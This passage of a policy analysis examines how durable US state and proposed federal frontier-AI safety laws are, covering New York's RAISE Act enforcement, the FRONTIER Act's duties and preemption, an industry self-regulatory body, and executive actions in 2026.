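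The Act also lets the state write rules to carry it out. This power could help DIGIT keep up with new models without a new statute, but it could equally let a future head loosen the requirements.

DIGIT will review companies' safety frameworks with the help of a new Binghamton University research centre that has $55 million in donations and capital funding. The centre plans to evaluate advanced models independently. However, the Act's main duties concern published documents and reports, so the centre may depend on developers for access to unreleased models, as the British and American institutes do.

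On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, provide technical help with other investigations and develop policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Her office has also encouraged AI company employees to report wrongdoing.

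James created the unit by announcement, so a successor could close it the same way, but the attorney general would still have the power to enforce the Act. New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately from the governor, which gives the Act some protection against one hostile official. If a governor weakened DIGIT, the attorney general could still sue developers, though the state might know less about what they were doing.

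### Whether agreement with industry makes a law last

The narrower laws appear to have done better. Colorado's broad Act never applied, Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. California's narrower SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York copied much of it, and so did Illinois, whose law adds independent audits and takes effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard for reporting critical incidents. Agreement on a modest law in one state seems to have made similar laws easier to pass elsewhere, and later legislators can add to the model, as Illinois did.

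But SB 53 is the only one of these narrower laws with any record, and that record covers just eleven months under the governor who signed it. By comparison, the Consumer Product Safety Act was almost nine years old when Congress removed many of its original procedures. Agreement within a state also doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing. Colorado's replacement law had unanimous support in the governor's group, but McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reported that both xAI and the department were expected to challenge the new law as well. Congress could also override all of these laws.

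A narrow law may last because it requires little. Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so complying takes them much less work than proving a model safe would. EPIC complained that Colorado's replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if the replacement survives for twenty years, the original law's duty to prevent discrimination will never have taken effect.

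The gap between signing a law and applying it may matter as much as the law's breadth. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Colorado's first Act was due to take effect more than 20 months after signing, and legislators then extended the delay. The EU also postponed duties that companies had not yet begun to follow. Before a law takes effect, no inspectors have jobs that depend on it, and few people will miss a right they have never used. Without the delay, Colorado might not have had a law at all, because Polis had made clear that he was relying on it. Supporters of the next broad bill could ask for a shorter delay, or for some duties to begin immediately, so that repeal would take away protections already in effect.

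## The US federal AI regulator now being drafted

Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would create a federal regulator for frontier AI or put the existing testing centre into law, but none had passed Congress by early December 2026. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would place binding duties on developers and stop states from imposing similar ones. President Trump has relied on executive orders and voluntary agreements. Google and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have backed plans for an industry body to write and enforce the rules.

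| Design | Overseer | Duties on developers | What can run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | Voluntary | Yearly funding |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | CAISI, outside NIST | Binding | Authorised funding after 2029; limits on state laws after three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Binding | Emergency orders, after 45 or 90 days |
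| Industry body | Private board under a federal agency | Voluntary at first in Google's plan, binding later | Companies' contributions, unless a law requires them |
| Executive order (June 2026) | National Security Agency | Voluntary | The order, if a president revokes it |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The companies and their auditors | Voluntary | Companies' willingness to take part |

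### From a testing centre to a regulator

The Future of AI Innovation Act is the most modest design. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it with two colleagues in April 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis within NIST, the government's standards agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other organisations urged Congress that October to put the institute into law, but the full Senate never voted on the bill. Enacting it would have made it harder for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to rewrite the institute's purposes in 2025, but would not have required companies to submit to testing.

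The Great American AI Act went much further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. It would have moved the institute's successor, CAISI, out of NIST and let it license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and be audited every six months.

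The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, but Congress could still have appropriated only $10 million. The draft's limits on state laws would have ended after three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and transparency duties would expire then too, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes an end date only for the limits on state laws. Either way, CAISI would have needed new funding at about the time companies wanted Congress to renew those limits. CAISI's supporters and the companies could then have traded support for each other's requests. But opponents of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) used a similar renewal in 1981 to rewrite its statute.

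*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. The consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, criticised its limits on state laws. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". ArcaMax reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed CAISI's survival in 2025, ran advertisements against the limits in Trahan's state.

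In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, mainly because it would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. California's law, by contrast, lets a company comply with a vague safety framework, and he gives xAI's as an example. But he thinks the draft's limits on state laws would do more harm than the rest of it would do good. He also notes that CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but it is unclear whether it could penalise one for ignoring what the auditor said.

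### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split their draft into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

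The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit. Once its spending reaches $10 billion and its revenue reaches $5 billion, it must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

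Under the draft law, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore justify a more dangerous model by predicting larger benefits. For example, precautions too weak for an ordinary chatbot might be acceptable for a model expected to speed up medical research. There is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk, so a later government could relax the standard without changing its wording.

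The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the post has no fixed term or removal protection. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If companies learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

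### The cheapest way to end each duty

The table lists the easiest way for a later government to stop each duty from working, even if the text of the Act stays the same.

| Duty | Cheapest route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, yearly audit, model reports and registration | Bring no cases, and issue no rules that let states sue | Attorney General and Under Secretary |
| Reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | Never open the reporting channel | Under Secretary |
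| Reporting every three months on risks from a company's own use of its models | Agree on a slower schedule with the company | Under Secretary |
| Hiring a licensed verifier | License no verifiers | Under Secretary |
| Verifier's duty to refer an imminent danger within 72 hours | Ignore the referral | Commerce Secretary |
| Obeying an emergency order | Let the order lapse | Commerce Secretary |
| Yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence | Repeal the requirement | Congress and the president |

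Only the last route needs a vote. The president can dismiss the officials who control all the others.

Verification is the most fragile duty, because it does not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation able to do the work. The Under Secretary must write licensing rules within 180 days, and a court could enforce that deadline. But the bill sets no deadline for granting a licence, and the Under Secretary must first find every element of the applicant's plan adequate. An Under Secretary who rejected every application would prevent the duty from starting. A rejected applicant could sue but would probably win no more than a second review.

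Even a working verifier could not make a company fix a problem. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the Under Secretary would receive the verifier's opinion of that response. The bill penalises companies that withhold access, miss reports or mislead the government, but not those that reject the verifier's advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

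State attorneys general could sue under the federal law if they opted in, but they might not be a reliable backup. They would opt in under rules that the Under Secretary "may" write but doesn't have to, so a company could argue that without those rules no state has a right to sue. If a state did sue, the US Attorney General could halt its case by filing another over the same violations and then settle for a small fine.

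The requirements for safety frameworks, audits and model reports would be better protected. They would take effect on dates set by the Act, whether or not the Under Secretary had written any rules. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that ignored these duties under one Attorney General might be penalized under the next. Outsiders could also tell from the published documents which companies had stopped complying. A court could still strike down some of the publication duties on free speech grounds, which xAI has already raised against Colorado's first AI law.

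The bill provides no money for licensing or supervising verifiers, and the fees it allows may cover only the cost of registration. Congress could therefore weaken the Act by not funding this work.

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that the Commerce Secretary could use to stop a company from developing, releasing or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only if the Secretary makes a new finding. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model on the same ground. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would leave the government with no alternative if the Secretary refused to act.

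### Full and floor preemption

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. This full preemption would displace stricter state laws as well as weaker ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

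This is narrower than the June draft, which covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought judges would consider a law's effect as well as its wording. He cited the Supreme Court's decision that California could not ban the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. On that reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

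But the new clause has no end date. It would also apply as soon as the Act became law, while most of the federal duties on developers would begin a year later. States might argue that their existing obligations are not "new", but the sponsors' summary would weaken that argument. In the meantime, a company might have no enforceable duty to publish a safety framework under either state or federal law.

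On 19 November Trahan published a plan to replace this clause with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would still apply. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear whether she has fixed the problem with licensing verifiers.

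Incident reporting shows how the two kinds of preemption differ once the federal duty weakens. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and the FRONTIER Act give them 72 hours. The table covers the case where neither state repeals its law.

| Later event | Full preemption | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Congress extends the federal deadline to 30 days | 30 days everywhere | 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California |
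| Congress repeals the federal duty but not the preemption clause | No deadline anywhere | Both state deadlines apply |
| Federal officials stop enforcing the 72-hour deadline | State deadlines stay blocked | California's deadline stays blocked; New York's may survive |

The last row shows a weakness of floor preemption. A federal duty that is strict on paper would displace a looser state law even if nobody enforced the federal one. New York's position would depend on whether an equally strict law counts as more protective. Audit requirements would be even harder to compare, since one law might require more frequent audits and another more thorough ones.

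The technology industry's main gain from a federal law would be full preemption of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $561 billion is tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

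Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year limit in the June draft. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later he unseated a state senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

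### An industry body under federal supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that American stockbroking firms must join. It writes and enforces their rules, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Mark Thomas, a lawyer, proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he wanted the body running by the end of the year. Bloomberg reported the same month that the White House was reviewing a plan that Bessent had helped develop.

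*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, summarises Google's proposal, under which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a private regulator supervised by a federal agency could regain some of the independence that regulators lost when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss commissioners at will. The president could replace the agency's head but not the members of the regulator's board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, serve staggered terms of more than four years, and be removable only by the board. A levy on companies that sell computing power would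 fund the regulator, with minimum and maximum rates set by statute. The regulator could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow a government agency to do.

The president would still have a good deal of control. Courts do not let private bodies make binding rules on their own, so the supervising agency would have to approve every rule, and under Thomas's plan it could also veto new board members. Under a hostile government, the board would therefore be better at keeping strong rules than at adopting new ones. The legal argument is also vulnerable because a court might treat the board as part of the government, especially if the government chose its first members. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for an accounting oversight board that Congress had described as a private corporation, after both sides in the case accepted that it was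 part of the government.

Industry influence is the more familiar worry. Nguyen and colleagues compare the proposal to credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the companies whose products they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. They would also tie funding to model access in multiyear agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas expects that, without pressure, an industry body would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. He would let the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. This would build on powers that the SEC and the federal energy regulator already have over similar bodies.

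### What the president has done without Congress

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to test new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before their release. On 12 June his Commerce Department used export control laws written for other purposes to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas recounts that officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks. A company that volunteers a model for testing therefore cannot know what the government will do with a bad result.

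On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. The following week Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report, so its proposals may arrive soon after the new Congress meets in January.

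A later president could end all of these arrangements without consulting Congress. The American AI Security Act would put an NSA review into statute, so abolishing it would take another Act. However, the NSA would probably keep many of its findings secret, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether later reviews were as thorough as the first.

### Whether a bill written by both parties would last

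When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, they argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". The history of older regulators gives this claim limited support. The Consumer Product Safety Act passed the House by a wide margin, but Congress removed much of it nine years later. Most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute has survived, although hardly any Republicans voted for it. But almost every member of Congress supported the 2008 CPSC reform, and the agency still issues safety rules for infant products under it.

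Votes from both parties can reflect broad support for a law, or a deal in which each side got something it valued. After the law passes, it matters whether each side still needs the other to keep its part. Under the June draft, industry would have had to return to Congress after three years to renew its protection from state laws. The FRONTIER Act would give industry that protection immediately and permanently, while many of the safety duties would depend on officials whom the president can dismiss. Companies could then lose interest in the duties without risking that protection.

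The partnership was also under strain within four months of the bill's introduction. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, and about two weeks later Trahan published her plan for floor preemption without Obernolte's agreement. One dispute over a bill does not disprove a claim about laws, but it suggests that this compromise depended a lot on a Republican majority in the House. Bullock noted in July that neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of their party's leaders.

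### Acting now or waiting

Bullock's best argument for acting quickly is that an agency needs years to hire experts and learn to write good rules, and the government may need both suddenly. He accepts that Lutnick's department might run the new system badly at first. But the legal powers would be ready if officials later took the risks more seriously. Without a law, officials would have to improvise again, as they did with Fable 5. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a similar case when the bill appeared, warning that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte).

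The main argument for waiting is that Congress rarely returns to a subject, so a weak law could block better state laws for many years. Bullock shares this worry, so he wanted narrower limits on states before Congress passed anything. Another reason to wait is that the science is immature. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to measure the dangers of frontier models, and that a test result can go out of date when a company modifies the model. They still want work to begin now, with regulators checking companies' processes and treating early test results as provisional.

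The election makes waiting more attractive to supporters of strict rules. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and Democrats will control the committees that write its successor in the next Congress. They also gained governorships and now hold 30 of the 50. Each strict law those states pass will give companies another reason to want a federal one, so the industry may accept stronger duties in 2027 than it would have in 2026.

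But Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. They need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and to override a veto they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Trump's Commerce Department will also be the first to carry out any law passed before January 2029, unless the law assigns the work to another body.

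Congress could reduce the risk of acting early by preempting state laws only while the federal duties are being carried out. For instance, state audit laws could stay in force until licensed verifiers started work, and take effect again if the government stopped licensing verifiers. The industry would then have a reason to object if an official refused to license any verifiers, because companies would face state regulation. Republicans might accept this more readily than floor preemption, because companies would still get a single national rule as long as it was being applied.
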